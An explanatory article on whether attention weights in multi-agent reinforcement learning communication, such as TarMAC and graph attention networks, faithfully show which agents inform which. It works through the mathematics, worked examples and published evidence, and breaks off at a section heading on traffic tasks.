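# Do attention weights show what learning agents tell each other, and to whom?

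## How agents learn to communicate through attention

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in one environment and improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The agents may be simulated cars at a crossroads, robots searching a building or units in a video game. Many designs let the agents send each other messages, and the agents learn what to send during training.

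Agents often use attention to combine the messages they receive. The receiving agent gives each message an *attention weight* between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and blends the messages in those proportions. Anyone with access to the agents can print the weights as a table or heat map (an *attention map*), and researchers often read such a map as a record of who is telling what to whom. To judge whether they are right, we need to know where the weights come from.

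### Why agents send messages

Agents gain from messages because none of them sees everything. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) uses the predator-prey task as its example. Several predators move around a square grid in search of a stationary prey. Each predator sees only a small area around itself, and the reward grows as more of them reach the prey. A predator next to the prey can see where to go, but one in the far corner can only wander unless another predator sends it useful information.

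Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, use an extreme case, a traffic task in which each car knows only its own location and has to choose between gas and brake. Teammates' behavior also keeps changing while they learn. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe communication as a way to reduce uncertainty about both the other agents' behavior and the surroundings.

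The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each timestep, agent $i$ receives an observation $\omega_i$ that reflects part of the environment's state. It then draws an action from its policy $\pi_i$, a function that assigns a probability to every available action. The team receives a reward $r_t$, and training adjusts the policies to raise the expected value of

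$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number such as 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Messages appear nowhere in this sum. They matter only insofar as they lead to better actions.

### Training messages with a task reward

Agents may have difficulty learning a useful code from a reward for catching prey. Foerster and colleagues explain that a sender benefits from a helpful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from sending that message again. The agents therefore have to learn to send and interpret the message together, but random exploration rarely produces both behaviors at once.

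Foerster and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, an agent learns which messages to send the same way it learns which moves to make, by trying one, seeing whether reward follows, and adjusting. In the second, agents exchange real numbers during training, and the sender's output is connected directly to the receiver's input, so the whole team behaves like one large neural network. Training can then compute a *gradient* through the channel, which estimates how a small change in each number in the message would have altered the receiver's error. This gives the sender's network a detailed correction instead of only a success or failure. After training, the messages were converted back to discrete symbols because the tasks allowed only those.

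*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, a model in which agents learn continuous messages alongside their policy. According to *When to Communicate* (2026), every agent broadcasts its hidden state (the vector in which its network summarizes what has happened so far) and receives the average of its teammates' hidden states. Averaging is simple and easy to train, but an irrelevant message influences the average as much as a relevant one of the same size.

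### TarMAC, step by step

*TarMAC* (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication; Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Its motivating example is a search-and-rescue team, where news of smoke in the kitchen helps the firefighter but is of little use to the bomb-defuser. Later work uses the design as a reference point.

Each agent runs a recurrent network whose hidden state $h_i$ encodes its past observations, actions and incoming messages. From this state the network computes probabilities for the next action, and also an outgoing message with two parts:

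$$m_i = [\,k_i,\; v_i\,].$$

The *signature* $k_i$, which other authors call a key, is a vector that receivers use to determine how relevant a message is. The *value* $v_i$ carries the content. In most of the experiments, the signature had 16 numbers and the value had 32. The sender broadcasts both parts to every agent, and the message takes effect at the next timestep.

Receiver $j$ computes a vector of its own, the *query* $q_j$, from its hidden state. It has the same length $d_k$ as a signature. The receiver compares its query with each incoming signature by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and then divides by the square root of the length:

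$$s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The score $s_{ji}$ is high when the query and signature point in the same direction and are long. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this form of attention for text. It was meant to prevent a suspected problem in which dot products of vectors with many entries grow large and push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls.

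The softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(s_{jl})}.$$

Finally the receiver adds up all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i.$$

This sum is the *aggregated message*, and it is all the receiver's policy gets from that round of communication, without the separate values. The $N$ messages include the receiver's own, so an agent can put most of its weight on itself. Das and colleagues found that this helped, especially for an agent that has already reached its goal and only needs to stay there.

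For example, suppose each signature has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and we ignore the receiver's own message. The query is (2, 2, 0, 0). Three senders broadcast the signatures (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and each value is a single number.

| Sender | Dot product | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
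| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The aggregated message is about 0.76, whereas a plain average would have given about 2.03. Sender 3 has the smallest weight but still supplies more than half of the message because its value is large.

TarMAC can also run a second round before anyone acts. The receiver merges the aggregated message with its hidden state,

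$$h'_j = \tanh\!\left(W\,[\,c_j \,\|\, h_j\,]\right),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers, the bars join two vectors end to end, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. From $h'_j$ the agent computes a fresh signature, value and query, and the procedure repeats. There are then two attention maps for one timestep. A value that agent 2 sends in the second round may also contain something that agent 2 took in from agent 3 in the first.

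### How reward shapes the weights

TarMAC agents learn which messages to attend to without direct supervision. During training, a *critic*, a separate network with access to every agent's hidden state and action, estimates how much reward the team can expect, and those estimates guide the changes to the agents' policies. Every step from signature to action is differentiable, so the same training signal also shapes the messages. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

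The calculus shows what that signal does to a weight. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the aggregated message $c_j$, that is, the direction in which a small change in $c_j$ would help most. Through receiver $j$, the gradient for a score is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_{ji}} = \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - c_j)\cdot g_j.$$

So training raises a score when the sender's value would move the aggregated message in a direction that helps the receiver, and lowers it when the value would move the message the other way. If a larger aggregated message would help the receiver in the example (take $g_j = 1$), the gradients for the three scores are about −0.44, +0.06 and +0.38. Training would lower sender 1's score and raise sender 3's, even though sender 1 currently has the highest weight.

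The correction to a score passes to both vectors that produced it, the receiver's query and the sender's signature, so they adapt to each other. In TarMAC's experiments, all agents shared one set of network parameters, so the same network learned to produce both the signatures and the queries matched against them. This training does not optimize the attention weights to be readable by people, so any readability is a by-product.

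### Gates and graphs

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) separates designs that use attention to choose communication partners from designs that, like TarMAC, use it to weight messages that have arrived. The best-known design of the first kind is ATOC, from *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018). Its "attention unit" takes one agent's encoded observation and intended action and outputs a probability that communication would help. If the probability is high enough, the agent recruits a limited number of other agents into a group, chosen largely by proximity, and a recurrent network merges their internal states. The unit is trained to predict how much better coordinated actions would do than independent ones. Nothing in it measures how much one agent draws on another, so an ATOC "attention" value is a different quantity from a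 TarMAC attention weight.

Singh and colleagues' IC3Net uses a simpler gate. At each step, each agent outputs 1 to speak or 0 to stay silent, and receivers average the messages that are sent. In one experiment, the prey could also communicate and earned reward until a predator reached it, and it learned to stay silent. Predators that competed with each other communicated until they reached the prey, then stopped. A closed gate blocks a message completely, whereas softmax attention gives every sender a weight above zero, so part of every message gets through. Das and colleagues considered this a disadvantage when agents compete, so they combined TarMAC with IC3Net's gate for those settings.

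Graph attention networks are the other design a reader will meet constantly. Here agents are nodes, and a link between two nodes means that one can receive from the other. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, developed the method for data such as citation networks, with no agents in mind. A node $i$ scores each neighbor $j$ and sums over its neighborhood $\mathcal{N}_i$:

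$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\text{LeakyReLU}\!\left(a^{\top}[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\right)\right), \qquad h'_i = \sigma\!\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Big).$$

Here $W$ and $a$ hold learned numbers, and LeakyReLU and $\sigma$ are simple nonlinear functions. The first index is again the receiver. Unlike TarMAC, a graph attention network uses the same vector $W h_j$ to determine the weight and supply the content, so it has no separate signature to examine for signs of addressing. Stacking layers relays information over several links, much like TarMAC's second round. Many versions also run several sets of weights (*heads*) in parallel, so they have no single attention map to read.

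### Attention over senders is not attention over words

Most people who have seen an attention map have seen one for text or images, showing how a translation model weights the words of a sentence or how an image model weights the regions of a picture. Veličković and colleagues refer to the use of attention in translation when they suggest that analyzing a graph network's attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

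The analogy has a gap in it. When a text model puts weight on the word "smoke", a person can look at the word. When one agent puts weight on another, the map points to a vector of numbers that a second trained network produced, and that vector has no meaning fixed in advance. The words of a sentence also do not adapt to the model that reads them, whereas a sender's signature and value have changed throughout training together with the receivers' queries. (A text model does transform words into vectors internally, which causes troubles of its own, but at least the starting point is legible.)

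### What people claim the weights show

Das and colleagues write that TarMAC agents are interpretable through attention probabilities that allow "inspection of which agent is communicating what message and to whom". Later papers make similar claims. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) credits attention with "interpretable communication flows" that can reveal how a decentralized team collaborates. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) describe the intuition behind one explanation method, which is that higher attention means greater influence. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) describes attention coefficients as encoding a neighbor's relative contribution. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026),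 which still uses queries, keys and values, treats the coefficients as the importance of each agent's value.

*The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned continuous messages are opaque and hard to interpret or verify. Attention weights are appealing because a single number, such as 0.67, looks easier to read than a 32-number vector.

But the claim bundles together three questions, and evidence for one answer is not evidence for the others:

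- *Whom does the receiver rely on?* This concerns the effect of a message on what the receiver does. In the example above, would the receiver have acted differently if sender 1 had sent something else?
- *Whom does the sender address?* This concerns the sender's side, and whether its message singles out some receivers over others. TarMAC senders never name a recipient. Das and colleagues call the targeting implicit: a message may be meant for "cars travelling on the west to east road", and not for car 2 as such. Since a weight depends on the query as well as the signature, a high weight could come from a sender that aims well or from a receiver whose query matches nearly everyone's signature about equally well, in a small team.
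- *What does the message say?* This concerns the value. Sender 1 sent 0.1, and the weight of 0.67 would be the same if 0.1 stood for "the prey is to the north" or for "the road is clear", or for nothing at all.

An attention map has a row for each receiver and a column for each sender. Each row sums to 1 by construction, but a column need not, so a sender may get high weights from the whole team or from nobody. Rows and columns contain the same weights, all computed at the receiving end, so they are not separate evidence of whom a receiver relies on and whom a sender addresses.

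### Four terms for testing the claim

The terms *faithful* and *plausible* come from research on explaining language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a car brakes before a junction while its attention map shows a high weight on a car already in the junction. The map is a plausible explanation of the braking because a human driver would watch the same car. It is faithful only if the message from that car contributed to the braking. If the braking car has learned to brake at that spot no matter what messages it receives, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

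Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They conclude that human judgment can establish only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful, and that calling a mechanism such as attention "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs testing. Both conclusions also apply to teams of agents. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree and should be assessed for particular models and inputs.

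The other two terms come from Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A predator that sends one vector when the prey is in view and another when it is not meets this definition, even if no teammate reacts. An agent shows *positive listening* if its behavior changes when the message changes. In the formal definition, one compares the policy's behavior given a message $m$ with its behavior given a vector of zeros:

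$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where $o$ is the receiver's observation and the distance is between the courses of events that the two policies are expected to produce. A predator that turns left on receiving $m$, and would have gone straight on receiving zeros, shows positive listening.

Either can occur alone. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver may ignore messages however informative they are. Conversely, a receiver could react to messages that are pure noise, which would still count as listening in this technical sense. Lowe and colleagues admit that the definitions are loose and that most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree, so it is usually more useful to ask how strongly agents signal or listen than whether they do so at all.

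Positive listening helps show which senders a receiver relies on. Positive signaling helps show whether a message could carry any information, but not what that information is. Neither shows whether a message was addressed to a particular teammate, because a sender can inform a teammate and change what that teammate does with a message broadcast to everyone.

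## What the mathematics of attention rules out

An attention weight is a factor in one term of a sum, and the receiver's policy gets only the sum. Simple algebra therefore limits what the weight can show, whatever task the agents learn. The same algebra gives the fairly specific conditions under which a reader can take a weight at face value.

### Large weights on small values

In the three-sender example, the sender with the lowest attention weight contributed the most to the aggregated message. When the values are vectors, the size of a contribution is the length (or *norm*) of the weighted value, $\alpha_{ji}\lVert v_i\rVert$.

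Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this measure to BERT, an early transformer model for text. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that separates passages, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the marker's value vector tended to be short where its weight was high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. In a German-to-English translation model, they also recovered more accurate word pairings from the weighted norms than from the weights alone.

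How much this matters depends on how widely the lengths vary. If all values had the same length, the weights would rank the contributions correctly. In BERT, a value's length was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. Two values at opposite ends of that range differ by a factor of about 1.56, so a sender with twice the weight of another would still contribute more. TarMAC's equations don't require the values to have similar lengths.

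A large contribution can still be uninformative. Suppose sender 3 sends the value 5 whatever it observes. The receiver can learn to treat that as a fixed offset, and even a weight of 1 would not make the value informative. Contributions can also cancel, as when values of 5 and −5 with equal weights sum to zero. Finally, the policy may not respond to the part of the aggregated message that a sender changes.

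### Rows, columns and leakage

An attention map shows how much each agent listens to each sender, since only its rows, each holding one listener's weights, have to sum to 1. If all four agents in a team put a weight of 0.7 on agent 1, agent 1's column sums to 2.8, and the other three columns share the remaining 1.2. This shows that all four agents attend heavily to agent 1, but not that agent 1 directed its message at any of them.

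Since every TarMAC agent broadcasts one message to the whole team, two receivers can weight that message differently only if their queries differ. A weight also depends on the other senders' signatures. Suppose sender 2 in the example changes its signature so that its score rises from 1 to 4. The weight on sender 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.12, although sender 1's signature and the receiver's query have not changed. On two successive attention maps, it would look as if sender 1 had started addressing a different agent.

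Das and colleagues correctly argue that a sender's signature affects how much of its message each receiver takes in. If one receiver's query is (2, 0) and another's is (0, 2), a sender can favor the first with the signature (3, 0) and the second with (0, 3). But the evidence for this kind of addressing is in how the signature changes with the sender's situation. Researchers can look for these changes if they record signatures and queries separately, but a single map of weights combines the two. This problem does not arise in designs where the sender explicitly picks its recipients.

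Even a small weight can leak information about an agent's state, and this "leakage" led Das and colleagues to add a gate for competitive settings. In the example, sender 3 has a weight of only 0.09, but if it switches its value between 0 and 5, the aggregated message changes by 0.45. A receiver that knows roughly what the others are sending could detect the switch. The receiver also applies the weight after the whole value has arrived, so a low weight doesn't guarantee privacy. In a fully cooperative team, leakage may be harmless.

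### Different weights, same message

Suppose three senders have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an aggregated message of 1. So do (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the receiver ignores the second sender, and (0, 1, 0), where it ignores the other two. Softmax can only approach a weight of zero, but it can produce (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which also gives 1. The policy receives the same number in every case, so its action cannot depend on which set of weights produced it.

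Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. With $N$ senders, there are $N$ weights to choose. Keeping a $d$-dimensional aggregated message fixed imposes $d$ equations, and making the weights sum to 1 imposes one more. That leaves at least

$$N - d - 1$$

dimensions in which the weights can change without any effect on the message. Because softmax weights are all positive, there is always room to move at least a little in these directions before a weight turns negative.

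For 20 agents that send single numbers, the formula gives 18 free dimensions. This case is realistic. On the hard version of TarMAC's traffic task, which has up to 20 cars, Das and colleagues found that messages with a single number as their value worked almost as well as messages with 64. They suggest that one real number can be divided into enough ranges to cover everything the cars need to convey. So agents can perform well even when their values have too few dimensions to determine the weights.

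Longer value vectors can remove the problem. Once $d$ is at least $N-1$, the formula no longer guarantees any freedom in the weights, and they are unique unless some sender's value is a combination of the others' with coefficients that sum to 1. By this count, TarMAC's usual 32 numbers are enough for 20 cars. But agents that share a network and see similar things may send nearly identical values, and then the receiver can shift weight between them with almost no effect on the aggregated message, however long the vectors are. The weights can also be unique with short vectors if the aggregated message is at an extreme. With values 0, 1 and 2, for example, an aggregated message of 0 requires all the weight to be on the first sender.

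Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that Brunner and colleagues had ignored how a model produces its weights. Alternative weights matter only if some set of queries and signatures could generate them, and short signatures limit which weights are possible. They constructed alternative weights for movie reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and the attention head they studied could not have produced any of them. The objection is a good one, but in the traffic case the model can still produce different weights that give the same message. Suppose 20 signatures of 16 numbers are fixed and only one receiver's query varies. The query has 16 dimensions, and keeping a scalar message constant removes one, so the query can generally still vary in about 15.

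Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT, it matched the raw weights on texts of fewer than 64 tokens (the length of its value vectors) and diverged from them as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, the raw weights' peak on the separator marker disappeared. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation with a similar method, which also keeps the weights summing to 1.

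In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, all three sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4) under Brunner and colleagues' method and to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) under Naim and Asher's. Each result is unique and reproduces the message, but the first gives sender 3 the most weight while the second weights all senders equally, so the ranking of senders depends on the researcher's choice of method. Naim and Asher also argue that their reduced weights can never be negative. This is incorrect, because their method reduces (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

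The choice of weights still makes a difference. Suppose sender 2's value rises from 1 to 3 while the weights stay fixed. With weights (0, 1, 0), the aggregated message becomes 3, but with (0.5, 0, 0.5) it remains 1. For fixed weights, each weight is exactly the rate at which the aggregated message changes with that sender's value. Weights keep this narrower meaning even though non-uniqueness undermines inferring them from an action.

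### When the weights carry the message

In practice the weights rarely stay fixed, because a sender can change its signature as well as its value. Suppose sender 1 always sends the value 0 and sender 2 always sends 1. At first the weights are (0.8, 0.2), so the receiver gets 0.2. Then sender 2 sees the prey and changes its signature, which shifts the weights to (0.2, 0.8), and the receiver gets 0.8. The receiver can now tell that sender 2 has seen the prey, even though neither value has changed. A researcher who looked for information about the prey only in the values would find none.

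A change in the receiver's own observation could also cause the same shift in weights, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), by changing its query, without any new information from either sender. The weights and the aggregated message would be the same in both cases, but only one involves communication about the prey.

For small changes, calculus separates the two routes:

$$dc_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, dv_i \;+\; \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - c_j)\, ds_{ji}.$$

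The first sum is the effect of changing the values, and the second is the effect of changing the scores. In the second sum, a sender matters more the further its value is from the current aggregated message. This is why the scores of senders 1 and 3 in the original example had gradients of similar size, even though sender 1 has seven times the weight.

If the signatures and queries stay constant, the second sum vanishes and the weights keep their simple meaning. The second sum also vanishes if all the values are equal, because the receiver then gets the same result however it divides its attention.

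### Weight with nowhere useful to go

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as −8, −9 and −10. A receiver therefore cannot mark all the messages as irrelevant, because its weights must still sum to 1.

In TarMAC, the receiver's own message provides an outlet. Where a design excludes that message, the weight has to land on teammates.

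Language models have the same problem on a large scale, and researchers call the tokens that absorb the surplus *attention sinks*. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. One attention head in Gemma 7B becomes active after an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens together too much. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through the model without the start marker.

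Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. The proof for a single layer runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the model puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero.
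2. To keep the output near zero, it must shrink those tokens' values to almost nothing.
3. At the trigger, it then has nothing left to average.

If attention weights must sum to a constant, an accurate model has to put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker whenever there is no trigger. Without that constraint, attention can solve the same task with no weight on the marker.

An agent that only sometimes needs a teammate's warning is in a similar position, but the theorem does not directly apply to it. TarMAC feeds the aggregated message into a recurrent network, which may learn to ignore the message when it isn't needed. In that case no sink has to form, and the weights stay on teammates whose messages have no effect. A high weight can occur without influence whether or not a sink forms.

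A sink can also be a real source of information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image models in which many tokens attend to the same one, and found two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns. Some had values less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those values to zero made little difference. Others had values of ordinary length and supplied a shared update to the whole image, and removing their contribution did have an effect. A bright column in a team's attention map could likewise belong to a scout that informs everyone or to an idle agent whose value is close to zero. Comparing the lengths of the values is an easy first check.

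Designers can also remove the constraint. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists gates that scale down the output of attention, as in Qwen3-Next, and a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention, as in GPT-OSS. Combining IC3Net's gate with TarMAC leaves the constraint in place, because the receiver must still divide a total weight of 1 among the remaining messages.

### Messages that contain other messages

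Attention weights may not identify where information came from, even if they accurately show whom a receiver listens to. Suppose agent 2 puts a weight of 0.8 on agent 3 in the first round of communication, and agent 1 puts 0.9 on agent 2 in the second. If agent 2 passed on what it had received unchanged, agent 3 would account for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of what agent 1 takes in, even if agent 1 had put almost no weight on agent 3. TarMAC's agents transform what they receive between rounds, so multiplying the weights gives only a rough guide.

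The best-performing design may be the one that mixes agents' information the most. On the hard traffic task, Das and colleagues raised the success rate from 84.6% to 97.1% by adding a second round of communication. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider relaying in multi-layer graph networks an advantage because it lets agents learn about others that are out of range.

Memory also mixes sources over time, so a message sent now may contain information that a third agent sent ten steps earlier. Brunner and colleagues make the same criticism of attention maps for text, which show links between single words although the model weights mixtures of them. They also found that a token's original word usually remained the largest single contributor to its mixture, even as its share fell from layer to layer. The problem disappears only if there is a single round of messages and senders compute their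 values from the current observation alone.

### One ranking for every receiver

Graph attention networks in their original form have a stricter limit. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the learned vector $a$ into two halves and rewrote the score as

$$\text{LeakyReLU}\!\left(a_1^{\top} W h_i + a_2^{\top} W h_j\right).$$

The network computes each attention score by adding one number from the receiver $i$ and one from the sender $j$. Because LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, the sender with the largest number gets the most attention from every receiver that can receive its messages.

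Suppose three senders contribute 3, 2 and 1 to their attention scores. A receiver that contributes 0 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If another receiver contributes −4, the sums are −1, −2 and −3. If LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, the weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The second receiver spreads its attention more evenly, but it cannot change the order. A firefighter and a bomb-disposal robot with the same neighbors would have to rank those neighbors in the same order.

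Brody and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with a lookup task in which each receiver had to find the one sender with a matching label. The original network with one attention head could not even fit its training data. With eight heads, each of which can rank the senders differently, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new cases. Their revised version, GATv2, applies the nonlinearity before the final weighting by $a$ and reached 100% accuracy with up to 100 labels.

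Whether a published attention map has this limit depends on the scoring formula:

- **Original formula.** HetNet, from Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication*, builds on it for teams of different kinds of robots. Because HetNet treats different types of link separately, the fixed ranking holds within each type and head. Seraj and colleagues also describe MAGIC, another communication system, as processing messages through graph attention networks.
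- **Formulas that compare receiver and sender.** TarMAC's dot product allows each receiver its own ranking. So does the attention in MAGAT, a system for robot path planning that *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* describes as matching queries with keys. More recent examples are *SACHI* (2026), which passes messages in a way that depends on the receiver, and *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses dot products.

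The original formula is still in use elsewhere. *MA-VLCM* (2026) has it in a critic, not in a channel between agents.

In a network that uses the original formula, the order of the weights in a row can show which senders the whole team favors at that moment, but it is not evidence of a special relationship between two agents.

### Weights as shares of credit

Because the weights sum to 1, they are easy to read as shares of credit for what the receiver does. Game theory has a standard way to divide credit, the *Shapley value*. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time, and record how much each one changes the payoff on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

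$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big],$$

where $v$ is the payoff of a group, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$. The Shapley values add up to the payoff of the full team. A player who never makes a difference gets zero, and two players who always make the same difference get the same amount.

The three-sender example shows how much this can differ from attention weights. The payoff here is the aggregated message, and the receiver recomputes its weights over whichever senders are present. With sender 3 alone, the message is 5. When sender 1 joins, it receives most of the weight and the message drops to 0.68, a change of −4.32. Across all six orders in which the senders can join, the change when sender 1 joins averages −1.23.

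| Sender | Attention weight | Weight × value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −1.23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 2.08 |

The most-attended sender gets the lowest score, because its main effect is to draw weight away from sender 3.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that unequal attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff. If they were, the payoff would have to be the total amount of attention, because Shapley values add up to the total payoff, and each player's value would be the attention it receives. But a player that attends to others always adds exactly 1 to that total, because its outgoing weights sum to 1. Every such player would then have a Shapley value of 1, which contradicts the assumption that some receive more attention than others. A player that only receives attention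 adds nothing to the total, so its value would have to be zero, which contradicts the fact that it receives attention.

The argument assumes that the remaining players redistribute their attention when someone leaves. If the weights stay fixed, any set of weights is also the set of Shapley values of a trivial game whose payoff is the sum of the weights of the players present, but that game is unrelated to what the receiver does. If the weights stay fixed and the payoff is the aggregated message, the Shapley values are the contributions in the table's third column, which match the weights only if every value equals 1.

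A related measure, *attention flow*, treats the attention weights across several layers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow through the whole network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that, for players in the same layer, the flow out of each one is its Shapley value if the payoff is the total flow. This works because they calculate the flow once and hold it fixed, so blocking one player does not affect the others. Unlike a single attention map, attention flow accounts for relaying, but it still leaves out the value vectors. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct. In a team of agents, it would not measure reward either.

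Researchers may not need a substitute for Shapley values in small teams. Five senders form only 32 possible groups, so researchers could calculate each sender's exact Shapley value for the receiver's action or the team's reward. Twenty senders form more than a million groups, but researchers can estimate the values by sampling random orders in which to add the senders. Removing one sender at a time takes less computation, but it fails when messages are redundant. If two cars send the same warning and either one is enough to make a third car brake, the third car still brakes when one warning is removed, so both seem useless. Their Shapley values are equal and positive, no matter how the braking car divides its attention between them.

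## What attention maps of trained agents show

The algebra shows how attention weights can mislead, but not how often they do in practice. Most of the evidence for trusting them comes from researchers who train a team, print its weights and check whether the pattern makes sense. Some look at a single moment of one episode, while others average the weights over hundreds of episodes.

### Four agents searching for colors

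Das and colleagues describe one TarMAC episode step by step. Four agents move around an image of colored shapes. Each agent sees its own coordinates and a 5-by-5 patch of the image around it. Agents 1 and 2 are looking for red, agent 3 for green and agent 4 for blue. The reward at every step is the fraction of agents on their targets.

| Step | Event | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 4 starts on red | |
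| 2 | Agent 3 is on green | Agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 4, and agent 3 to itself |
| 6 | Agent 2 passes over blue | Agent 4 attends to agent 2 |
| 8 | Agent 1 finds red | Agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 1 |
| 21 | All four are on their targets | Each attends mainly to itself |

Das and colleagues explain step 6 as a match between agent 2's signature, which "likely" encodes the blue it sees, and agent 4's query, which encodes its goal, also blue. They say agent 2's value encodes the coordinates that agent 4 needs, and agent 4 reaches blue by step 21. They hedge the claim about the signature but not the one about the value, although they infer both from the same pictures. They don't report trying to decode a color from a signature or coordinates from a value.

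This explanation may well be right, but a rule that ignores color would produce much of the same pattern. If the agents attended to whichever teammate had most recently come across a shape, they would attend to agent 4 at step 2, agent 2 at step 6 and agent 1 at step 8. To tell the two rules apart, one would need to know which teammates the other agents attended to at those steps, for example whether agent 1, which needs red, also attended to agent 2 when agent 2 passed over blue.

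It is also unclear whether agent 4 used the message. It reached blue up to 15 steps later and could have got there by exploring. Teams without communication had a success rate of 69.1% on this task. The self-attention at step 21 is even harder to interpret, because an agent that only has to stay put can do so whatever its attention weights are.

### Cars between junctions

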